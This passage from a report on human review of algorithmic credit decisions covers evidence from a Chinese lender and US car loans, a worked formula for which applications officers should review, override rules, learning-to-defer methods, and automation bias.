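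Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that private information explains the result. The slider changed lending most for newer customers, although suppliers should know more about long-standing ones, and the changes appear larger for listed companies than for private ones. Sutherland also considers salience, the possibility that the slider simply drew attention to the credit line. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely at the start, when the model has little payment history to learn from. If salience explains part of the result, some of the benefit came from getting staff to take a second look, and a simple prompt might do the same.

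### Twenty-four officers with an AI's recommendation

The most detailed evidence on people working with a model comes from a lender in Zhejiang province, China. Its officers made every decision until 2020, and its AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back. A new cap on interest rates, 24% for this company, stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more, and competition pushed the company towards businesses whose figures were less informative.

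Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, the AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, and it suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who helped the applicant apply. The loan officer makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

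| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The officers' terms brought in CNY 1,044 more per loan, or about 9%. But officers lowered the value of about 43% of the loans, and their largest loss was 24% of the amount the borrower drew, compared with a largest gain of 11%, even after Chen and colleagues trimmed the extremes.

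Officers made more money mainly by lending more. Their credit lines were 27% larger on average, and each yuan of credit line brought in roughly 8.1% under their terms, compared with 9.5% under the AI's. The calculation assumes that any money freed by the AI's smaller loans would have sat idle. A lender with more funds than borrowers should prefer the officers' results, but a lender short of funds might have done better with the AI's.

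Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. They identified soft information from the officers' written reasons and the other circumstances from the company's records. The table gives the effect of each circumstance on the officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount drawn. A figure of −1.00 means the officer's decision on a loan of CNY 100,000 was worth about CNY 1,000 less than it would have been without that circumstance.

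| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes are long | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
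| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision falls just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |
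| Decision falls in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Loans did worse when the officer knew the borrower's home province, which points to favouritism rather than useful local knowledge. Officers seldom visited customer officers in remote provinces, so they had less chance to catch misleading applications. The company displayed each officer's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who were behind approved worse loans.

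Chen and colleagues count loans to borrowers who also owe money elsewhere, and requests for documents the AI has already read, as signs of algorithm aversion. The first is debatable, since such loans are also complicated, and Jansen and Liu both found that people struggle with complicated loans. The second is more troubling, because an officer who asks to see the bank statements is doing what European data-protection authorities expect of a reviewer. When the analysis includes all twelve circumstances at once, the effect of these requests also shrinks to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

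The twelve circumstances together, with controls for month, industry and individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. A manager could use them to adjust working conditions, but they would be nearly useless for predicting which overrides will turn out well.

Until July 2024, the company judged its officers mainly by how many loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the default rate of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. As the table shows, soft information about family support and business prospects became more valuable after the change, and the damage from shared provinces and remote customer officers shrank. But busy hours and falling behind colleagues became more harmful. Officers also lost more on borrowers with other loans, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more once their pay depended on it.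 Responsibility for quality may also have made the work more tiring.

The company kept no group of officers on the old system for comparison, so other changes could explain some of this. At about the same time, it separated the lending department from the department that finds customers, which could have reduced pressure to approve weak applications.

### Would the same borrowers have defaulted?

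The extra CNY 1,044 depends heavily on the strong assumptions Chen and colleagues had to make about what would have happened under the AI's terms. In their worked example, the AI proposed a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company earned CNY 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much, CNY 50,000, and the company would have earned CNY 3,491. On that assumption, the officer added CNY 2,442 in profit.

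But the AI's limit would have allowed the borrower to draw the whole CNY 100,000. At the AI's higher rate, the profit would then have been about CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the company more than CNY 1,000. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that, across borrowers, those with larger limits draw more, but this may be partly because businesses that need more money ask for larger limits. When they recalculated assuming that borrowers draw a fixed amount, most of the effects in the table became weaker, and they do not report the average gain for this case.

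They also assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. Liu (2026), who also wrote the study of hard information above, calls this "most troubling" in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a discussion of the paper. The most important mistake an officer can make is to grant a larger loan over a longer term that pushes a business into default. The calculation would assume that the business would have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan as well. It would also imply that the AI's recommendations, which exist largely to limit risk, contain no information about default.

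About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defines as having a payment more than ten days late. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without those loans, and nine of the twelve effects remained. This check is inconclusive because it excludes the loans on which an officer's generosity may have done harm. The company nearly always recovers at least the principal, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and collectors put pressure on borrowers through relatives and business contacts. Late payment therefore costs this company less than it would cost a European bank, and the profit calculation leaves out the cost of collection. The average gain would disappear if the AI's terms had earned only 9% more than Chen and colleagues estimate.

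The data also contain no rejected applications, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping them, so the selective-labels problem arises here too. The company says that officers rarely reject an application the AI has approved, but it has not published a count. Liu suggests that the missing data would matter little if such rejections were below 5% of cases and a good deal if they were 20% to 30%. Officers may approve a doubtful loan only when they have heard something encouraging, in which case the study would overstate the value of soft information. The study may also understate the harm from poor incentives.

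Four effects remain in every alternative calculation that Chen and colleagues tried. Officers did better when they could explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow, and worse when they were behind on approvals, when the customer officer was in a remote province, and when the borrower had loans elsewhere. The effect of a shared province disappears in one of the calculations. The average gain, which a bank might most like to quote, is the least secure result in the study.

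### Car loans in the pandemic

A model learns from past data, so its advantage over loan officers should shrink when conditions change quickly. Khoei tested this with US car loans made from 2018 to 2022. Lenders that sell these loans to investors must report whether a person or an automated system approved each one.

Khoei looked for credit scores at which lenders suddenly switched more decisions to software. At Nissan's finance company, the share of automated approvals jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly the same, so if their loans turn out differently, the likely reason is whether a person or software made the decision.

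For loans made before the pandemic, Khoei found no difference in defaults between the two methods at these scores. Among loans made after it began, those that software approved were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36 months. The second figure is hard to take literally, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing a threshold changed who decided for only about 8% of borrowers. Khoei's estimate attributes the whole difference in defaults across the threshold to them, which multiplies any error in measuring that difference more than tenfold.

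Khoei's comparison between lenders gives more believable numbers. The 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used people, and the gap was widest for borrowers with low credit scores. But lenders differ in many other ways, and those that keep underwriters may also be more cautious in general.

After the pandemic began, automated loans were larger and longer than manual ones and covered more of the car's price. Khoei argues that underwriters became stricter because they had information the models lacked, namely that government support and payment holidays had pushed up credit scores and that some industries were about to lay off workers. Khoei infers this from the loans and did not observe the underwriters' reasoning. The automated loans also became more expensive, and higher payments may have caused some of the defaults.

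The gap narrowed over the following years as defaults on automated loans fell, probably because lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic. In the meantime, lenders could make little use of underwriters' advantage. Those with underwriters moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people, since their staff were already busy and new underwriters take time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take the loans.

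Khoei also reviews research on automated lending in the same crisis. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) found that online lenders to small American businesses cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 because their models had become unreliable. But Fuster and colleagues (2021) found that automation helped mortgage lenders handle a surge of applications that staff could not process quickly enough.

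### When a person adds value

The suppliers' staff helped with private businesses that had no public presence, which fits the idea that people help when they know something the model does not. This also explains how an underwriter can do worse than software on a complicated car loan while a loan officer improves on it by asking about a lawsuit. Reviewers have reason to rely on the model when the figures are complicated, and to call the customer when a fact is missing, such as the closing office in the first section's example.

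Lenders can transfer part of this advantage to the model. Once an officer has written down that a lawsuit will end in two months, software can use that fact. Chen and colleagues sorted the officers' notes by having people label 2,000 and then training a language model to classify the rest. Liu's results suggest this could be worthwhile, since officers gathered information well but weighed it badly. A lender could ask its officers to record what they learn and have the model produce a new estimate before anyone decides. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

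People can also help when conditions have changed since the model's data were collected. The useful knowledge is then about a whole industry or region, so a lender may benefit more if risk officers change the cut-off for everyone affected than if each loan officer adjusts a few files. The benefit lasts only until the lender updates its model, and only lenders that already have trained staff can get it, because no lender can hire and train a department in the first weeks of a crisis.

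Neither kind of knowledge does much good if officers have a reason to ignore it. The car lender's underwriters gained from underpricing, and the Chinese officers had an approval count posted on the wall. Judging officers by how their loans perform helped in China, but the harm from fatigue and competition between colleagues also increased, so a lender that makes this change should also review its officers' workload and stop displaying approval counts. Fairness matters as well as profit, and none of these results shows whether officers treated different groups of applicants fairly.

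## Deciding which cases a person judges

Talking to an applicant with a 1% predicted risk of default costs a lender as much as talking to one with a 10% risk, but talking to the lower-risk applicant will rarely change the decision. The lender therefore has to choose which applications its officers see.

### Four ways to divide the work

Under full automation, software approves or declines every application, and people deal only with appeals. This is the cheapest and fastest option, and two applicants with the same data get the same answer. It suits lenders whose staff would learn little that the model lacks, like the American underwriters who dealt with car dealers instead of borrowers. Its weakness is that nobody learns about facts missing from the data, such as an office that is closing. In the EU, a lender can refuse people this way only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR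 applies.

With a referral band, people judge only the doubtful cases. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) interviewed German bank staff about this arrangement, which often works like a traffic light. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no say when the light is green or red.

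One adviser told the institute about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker suggested processing their application by hand. They got that review because their adviser knew whom to ask. People who apply online have no adviser, so a lender that sends only a certain band of model scores to human review also needs a way for applicants outside that band to reach a person.

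Disagreement between two models can also mark a case as doubtful. According to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) credit card manual that dates from 2007, some banks combine a credit bureau's score with one based on the application form. Applicants who pass one cut-off and fail the other fall into a grey area, where the bank has the most to gain from a closer look.

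At the lender in Zhejiang, a person approves every case. This makes sense for large business loans, where a single default can cost more than an officer's salary. For small loans, human review costs more than it brings in and makes every applicant wait. It also doesn't remove the legal risk from the SCHUFA ruling.

The last arrangement is automatic approval with human review of every refusal. Most of an applicant's legal rights apply to refusals, and lenders can't identify wrongful refusals from repayment data, so human review may be their only check. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank describes a version in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements by lenders, academics and campaigners. Every week, a committee of mortgage, compliance and community affairs staff reviewed all refused mortgage applications from minority applicants. Aldridge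 reports that the bank refused African American applicants in its home market 25% less often than lenders there did overall. The bank also had sales targets and training for minority neighbourhoods, so the committee's own effect is unclear.

In the same collection, Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, complains that such reviews often just confirm the refusal. The reviews also cover only refused applicants, so officers spend time on applicants rated at 30% risk but never meet a customer rated at 9% whose employer is about to leave town.

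### What one review is worth

This example uses the loan from the first section, with invented amounts of G = €600 and L = €5,400, which give a break-even cut-off c = G / (G + L) of 10%. At an estimated risk of p, the expected profit is (G + L) × (c − p), so each percentage point between the estimate and the cut-off changes the expected profit by €60.

Suppose an interview is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by δ = 4 points. The customer at 9% ends up at either 13% or 5%. At 5% the officer approves the loan, as the software would have done, so the interview makes no difference. At 13% the officer declines it and saves the bank an expected loss of €180. Before the interview, its expected value is therefore half of €180, or €90. For an applicant at 11%, a rise to 15% still leads to a refusal, but a fall to 7% leads to a loan with an expected profit of €180. That interview is also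 worth €90.

An interview can change the decision only when the estimate lies within δ of the cut-off. There, its value is

value of review = ½ × (G + L) × (δ − |p − c|),

where |p − c| is the distance between the estimate and the cut-off. With these amounts, the bank gains €30 for each point by which that distance falls short of four. A review is worth €120 at the cut-off, €60 at 8% or 12%, and nothing at 6% or 14%.

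If a review costs €45, including the officer's time and the loss of customers who won't wait, it pays for itself when the estimate is within 2.5 points of the cut-off, which gives a band of 7.5% to 12.5%. The 8% to 12% band in the first section would be right for a lender whose reviews cost €60.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the loan. For a €1,000 loan with the same proportions, G + L is €600, and a review is worth at most €12, at the cut-off. A review therefore doesn't cover its cost at any level of risk, which is a good reason to automate small consumer loans. For a €100,000 loan, G + L is €60,000, and a €45 review is worth its cost when the estimated risk is between about 6.2% and 13.8%. A loan that size needs a longer review, but the lender can afford one, since a review at the cut-off is worth €1,200.

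The figure for δ is the hardest to obtain. An officer may feel much better about an applicant after a phone call, but δ includes only the part of that change that predicts repayment. A lender can have officers record a revised estimate of default risk after each interview and later compare these estimates with actual defaults. If officers lower the estimate from 9% to 5% for a group of applicants and 7% of the group defaults, the interviews justified a reduction of two percentage points, half the reduction the officers made.

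Assuming that a check is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate is also a simplification. Suppose instead that one check in twenty finds a forged payslip and raises the estimate by 38 percentage points, while the other nineteen lower it by 2. For an applicant at 3%, a forged payslip raises the risk to 41% and the expected loss to €1,860. Avoiding that loss one time in twenty is worth an average of €93 per check, so the check pays for itself even for applicants far outside the band. The decision to check for rare but serious facts should therefore not depend on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. These checks should also be cheap, and software can do many of them.

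### When reviewers ignore what they find

An interview is valuable only when it turns up information that contradicts the model's recommendation, because information that supports it doesn't change the decision. Automation bias leads reviewers to ignore some of the contradicting information. If they ignore half of it, each review is worth half as much. The table shows the value of one review before subtracting its €45 cost.

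| Estimated risk | Reviewers use all contrary information | They ignore half | They ignore 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €120 | €60 | €36 |
| 9% or 11% | €90 | €45 | €27 |
| 8% or 12% | €60 | €30 | €18 |
| 7.5% or 12.5% | €45 | €22.50 | €13.50 |
| 6% or 14% | €0 | €0 | €0 |

When reviewers ignore half, the band shrinks to between 9% and 11%. When they ignore more than 62.5%, no review pays for itself, even at the cut-off. On these figures, a lender that suspects its officers of following the model too closely should send them fewer cases until it has fixed the problem.

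Reviewers can also err the other way and override the model for no good reason. With a cut-off of 10%, a groundless reversal costs €60 for each percentage point between the estimate and the cut-off, or €30 at 9.5% and €240 at 6%. Sending reviewers only the cases close to the cut-off limits that loss. In the field experiment that Tian Lu describes to ASU News, the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, and frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

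### What the sum leaves out

The formula counts only the lender's money, but an applicant who would have repaid may lose a car, and the job that depends on it, if the lender refuses the loan. A lender can include that harm in the formula. If it values preventing each such refusal at €50 on top of the profit, the upper edge of the band moves from 12.5% to about 13.3%, and the lower edge doesn't change.

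Fairness also depends on whose cases the model handles badly. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University who contributed to the San Francisco Fed collection, points to evidence that lower-income and minority households more often have unusual features in their applications, such as missed payments caused by an illness that is now over. An interview may move the estimate for these applicants by more than four points, so their band should be wider. A lender can do this without using ethnicity or income by referring applications with short credit histories or with entries that were rare in the model's training data.

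But human judgement can bring unfairness back. In the same collection, Dan Immergluck, a researcher on community lending, cites a case in which an American lender, Deposit Guaranty, favoured non-minority applicants when it overrode scores.

Legal duties also apply to cases outside the band. A consumer in the EU whom software has refused at 20% can demand a review, even though the formula assigns that review no value. The lender has to budget for these cases separately.

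A shock can make all the inputs wrong at once. If falling recoveries raise the loss on a default to €6,900, the cut-off drops to 600 / 7,500, or 8%, and the bank can now expect to lose money on some applicants whom the software approved last month. Models may also predict badly in a recession, partly because struggling households may pay their secured debts before their credit cards, according to the FDIC manual. An interview can reveal more when the estimates are less reliable. If δ rises from four points to five, the band widens by two points at a time when officers may already be busy.

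### How many officers the band needs

Suppose the example lender receives 10,000 applications a month, including 300 for each percentage point of estimated risk between 6% and 14%. The band from 7.5% to 12.5% then contains 1,500 cases, which take 750 hours to review at 30 minutes each. An officer has about 125 hours a month for cases after meetings, training and leave, so the lender needs six officers. The table compares the four arrangements using the same formula and a cost of €45 per review.

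| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Officers | Value of reviews | Cost of reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Referral band, 7.5% to 12.5% | 1,500 | 6 | €123,750 | €67,500 | +€56,250 |
| Human approval of every case | 10,000 | 40 | €144,000 | €450,000 | −€306,000 |
| Review of every refusal | 2,750 | 11 | €72,000 | €123,750 | −€51,750 |

Reviewing every refusal costs this lender about €52,000 a month more than automation, though a lender may decide that the protection for applicants is worth it. The band's advantage depends on officers using contrary information. If they ignore half of it, the same band loses €5,625 a month, and the best the lender can do is narrow the band to 9% to 11% and earn €4,500.

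If the lender hires only three officers and they still see all 1,500 cases, they have 15 minutes for each. Reading the file takes as long as before, so they will probably cut the phone call first and lose most of what they could have learned. If the shorter review moves the estimate by two points instead of four, the value of the reviews falls from €123,750 to €36,000.

The alternative is to keep the 30-minute reviews but limit them to the 750 cases closest to the cut-off, from 8.75% to 11.25%. That preserves about €76,000. To match it, 15-minute reviews would have to yield nearly three of the four points. A lender short of staff should therefore usually narrow the band rather than shorten the reviews.

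Six officers are also too few in practice, because the calculation leaves no slack. In a month of 20 working days, the team can handle 75 cases a day. If 100 arrive on a Monday, either 25 customers wait or each case gets 22 minutes. If a tenth of the 2,000 applicants whom the software refuses above 12.5% ask for a review, the team needs another 100 hours a month. In a shock that raises δ to five points, the band would contain 2,100 cases and need more than eight officers. A lender should decide beforehand which cases to drop when the queue grows, because otherwise officers will rush their reviews.

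### Rules for overrides

A band determines which cases officers judge. Officers also need rules for departing from the recommendation, and these should differ for approvals and refusals. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the credit card manual, defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who failed the cut-off, and a high-side override as refusing one who passed. The names refer to credit scores, where a low score means high risk.

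If a reviewer wrongly approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override), the mistake eventually shows up as a default. The lender gets no such evidence when a reviewer wrongly refuses someone who scored above it (a high-side override), because the loan is never made. Refusals therefore need at least as much written evidence as approvals, although many lenders will worry more about the approvals.

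The FDIC also sorts overrides by their basis. An informational override relies on a fact that the score does not include, a policy override on a special rule for a type of application, and an intuitional override on judgement alone. In the example, review adds value only when it brings in new facts, so a lender has little reason to allow intuitional overrides. An officer who cannot name such a fact should follow the model, but can still report a suspicion that the model is wrong about a whole type of customer.

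#### Who signs

The officer can decide alone on cases inside the band, since a mistake there costs little on average, but a risk officer should sign decisions outside it. The applicant at 15% with a new job contract is five points above the cut-off, so the contract has to lower the estimate by more than five points before the loan makes sense. An interview in the example moves the estimate by only four. Approving a loan that far above the cut-off calls for stronger evidence than usual and a signature from somebody with no stake in the sale.

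Similarly, under Article 173 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Integrity of assignment process*, a party that does not directly benefit from the lending decision must complete or approve banks' risk ratings of corporate borrowers. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, is stricter and requires the risk function to review overrides by the business lines before they take effect. Applying such a rule to all 1,500 cases in the example would require a second person to review about 750 overrides a month, so it fits corporate lending better than small consumer loans.

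Stein wants only a few senior employees to be able to override the AI's assessment, because each additional person is another chance to treat similar applicants differently. But this can leave the officer who spoke to the customer without the authority to act on what they heard. Giving these officers full authority within the band of cases referred to them, and reserving exceptions outside it for a few risk officers, keeps most of the consistency and most of the benefit of officers' contact with customers.

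#### What the file must contain

For each override, the officer should record the fact, where it came from, and whether it raises or lowers the estimate. A note such as "Employer closes local office in June, customer told me by phone" is enough. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which the EBA quotes, requires banks that use their own ratings to calculate capital to document when staff may override a rating and who approves it. These banks must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, separately for each person responsible.

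Overrides also affect the model. If officers regularly move borrowers from one risk grade to another, the default rate in each grade partly reflects those moves. The EBA therefore expects banks to take overrides into account when they calibrate the model's estimates to observed default rates. The FDIC notes that lenders often keep the code that marks a loan as an exception even after the reason for it has gone. Without the code, nobody can compare these loans with the rest.

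#### How many overrides are too many

The FDIC says that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. The CBUAE requires limits on the number and size of overrides, and a bank must recalibrate or replace a model that its staff often override by a wide margin. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage suggests in the San Francisco Fed collection that frequent overrides may mean the score omits something important. The FDIC also treats a lack of exceptions as a warning, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to break.

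There is no official figure for how many overrides are too many. BankersOnline, a site for compliance staff at American banks, reported a rumour that examiners become suspicious above 10%, but added that the examiners' procedures contain no such number. In a discussion on the same site, *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, a contributor recalls a bank that allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides for six months after introducing automated underwriting, then cut the limits to 10% and 5%. These are undated anecdotes, but it is sensible to start with loose limits and tighten them after reviewing the results.

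Borrowing override limits from elsewhere is risky, as the example lender shows. Its interviews reverse half of the recommendations in the band, producing 750 overrides a month, or 7.5% of all applications. The FDIC calculates the low-side rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off who are approved. The lender approves 375 of those 2,750 applicants, or 13.6%. It declines 375 of the 7,250 who passed, a high-side rate of 5.2%. The lender would break both of the tighter limits in that anecdote even if its officers did everything right. A lender should base its limits on the width of its band and how often interviews reverse a recommendation.

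A monthly cap that stops overrides at a certain number makes an applicant's chances depend on the day of the month. In the EBA's *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, a respondent argues that limiting how many credit decisions staff may make under delegated authority would slow down service to companies and would not measure how good the staff are. A limit works better as a trigger for review. When an officer or a branch exceeds it, a risk officer reads a sample of the files while the overrides continue.

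#### Pay

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as published on the legal site LawPlayer, also requires member states to ensure that the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness does not depend on the number or proportion of applications they accept. Lenders may apply this principle in a way that suits their size and activities.

Rewarding only low default rates creates the opposite problem. A refused loan never defaults, so an officer earns the most by refusing every doubtful applicant. The Zhejiang lender's mixed formula avoided this, but a European consumer lender probably cannot copy the half that counts approvals. It could instead reward officers for the quality of a sample of their files, including refusals, as judged by someone who does not know how the loans turned out.

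### Learning to defer

A referral band sends people the cases near the cut-off, but those are often not the cases where they help most. An officer may be good at untangling the accounts of a self-employed builder scored at 15% but no help with a complicated applicant scored at 10%. A method called learning to defer uses past decisions to estimate how likely the model and each reviewer are to err on a case, then sends the case to whichever is least likely to err. A band refers cases roughly by the model's confidence alone, so it ignores how good the reviewer is.

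*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of learning to defer for fraud analysts at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A third program then distributes a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors while keeping each analyst's caseload manageable, because otherwise the best analyst would get every case.

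The period over which the program balances the work matters as much as the limit on each analyst's cases. If it balances the work over a month, an analyst can still get far too many cases on some days, so it has to balance each day or shift.

For each past case, the method needs the applicant's data, the true outcome, the cost of a mistake, one reviewer's decision and that reviewer's identity. Earlier methods for teams required every reviewer to have judged every case, which hardly any firm could arrange.

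Alves and colleagues tested it on a million artificial bank account applications generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a second model divided these roughly equally. Each analyst had about 2,900 past decisions to learn from. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting each missed fraud as 1 and each honest applicant turned away as about 0.057.

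| Who decides the flagged applications | First model flags 5% of honest applicants | First model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Second model decides alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, cases assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier method of learning to defer | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The new method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Assigning cases to analysts at random already beat using the model alone, so much of the gain came from having analysts at all. Choosing which analyst got each case reduced the cost by a further 15% in the first column and 9% in the second. Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, Alves and colleagues report that their method saved an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. It did no better than random assignment in one scenario, where the estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than guesses.

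The main reason for caution is that the analysts were simulated. Their mistakes followed a formula based on the applicant's data, which a model can probably learn more easily than the mistakes of a tired person. *FiFAR* (2023), a similar data set, uses 50 simulated fraud analysts because large collections of real reviewers' decisions are unavailable and expensive to make.

Some versions of the method train the model to specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues avoided this because the model would then be worst at the cases meant for people, which it would have to decide whenever too few analysts came to work. A lender with three officers instead of six would face that situation.

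Learning to defer is harder in lending than in fraud detection. A default may take a year or more to appear, and the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns as it works and receives a person's answer late, and only for the cases it sent to a person. Such a system learns nothing new about reviewers' skill from the cases it keeps for itself, so an early mistake about who is good at what can persist.

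The method can also harm the analysts it assigns cases to. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their error rate rises, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that the analyst has become worse. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data for the model. A lender that may want to use the method later can start by assigning its referred cases to officers at random and recording who decided each one.

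## How reviewers go wrong

A referral band loses half its value if reviewers ignore half of the facts that contradict the model. Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting sound advice from the model or by favouring some groups of applicants. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Suppose an officer hears that the employer of the customer at 9% is about to close its local office. If the officer approves the loan anyway because the model recommended it, they have followed wrong advice. If the model puts another applicant at 11% and correctly recommends refusal, an officer who approves the loan because twenty years in the job have taught them to trust a confident manner has rejected right advice. Prejudice is harder to spot because an officer may agree with the model on nearly every file, and so have a normal number of overrides, while still wanting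 an extra reason before approving an applicant with a foreign name. If the bank responds to blind agreement by telling all its officers to question the model more, it also gives the prejudiced officer more room to act on that prejudice.

Reviewers can also come to trust a model more or less without getting better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with four ways of presenting an AI's advice. People agreed with the advice more often with some of these presentations, but became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

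### Acting on an error and missing one

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as the officer at 9% did. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, if the software checks a payslip and raises no warning, an officer may take that as proof that the payslip is genuine.

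Omission matters most in work that starts from alerts. An investigator can read every money-laundering alert carefully and still miss a customer whose payments triggered none, so somebody also has to look at cases that raised no alert. Experiments seldom measure omission because it's easier to show people a wrong recommendation than to leave one out, so published rates of automation bias tend to cover only part of the problem.

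### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Workload is the best-known cause of reviewers' mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explains automation bias as a problem of attention. People with too much to do drop the independent check first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the evidence on time pressure alone is mixed and that the effect may depend on the task. The loan officers in Zhejiang who were behind on the day's approvals made worse decisions, which is consistent with the workload explanation but does not prove it.

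An AI system is harder to supervise when it is usually right. Suppose a model's recommendation is wrong in one file out of 50. An officer who handles 12 files a day gets a wrong recommendation about once every four working days, and on the other days every check confirms what the model said. The officer may not learn for a year which recommendation was wrong, so skipping the check looks like a sensible use of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people may overlook signs of an error or regard the system as better than their own judgement, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

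Reviewers may be most easily misled in the cases a lender sends them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted the wrong answer more often than not. A referral band also selects cases in which the model is unsure. Unlike the participants, however, a loan officer can phone the applicant for more information.

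Fear of blame can lead reviewers to accept the model's refusals too readily and to reject some of its sound approvals. If an officer approves an applicant against the model's recommendation and the loan defaults, the officer has to defend that decision alone. An officer who followed the model can point to its recommendation. Wrongful refusals rarely come to light, so refusing an applicant carries little risk of blame.

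### Why reviewers reject right advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. False alarms have a similar effect over time. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, an investigator learns to expect false alarms and may close the other five just as quickly.

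Reviewers also weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray described this trade-off in 1992, as *Stuck on Suggestions* recounts. It suggests that experienced reviewers will override the system more often than beginners, but their overrides won't necessarily be better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems, and the teams best at the questions were not the best at using the advice. One strong team relied on the AI too little, and one weak team relied on it too much.

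Reviewers find it harder to abandon a wrong answer when a second source agrees with it. When both AI systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to take the correct advice 64.5% of the time. The same can happen at a lender that shows its officers both a credit bureau's score and its own, since an officer with a hunch can usually find one score to support it.

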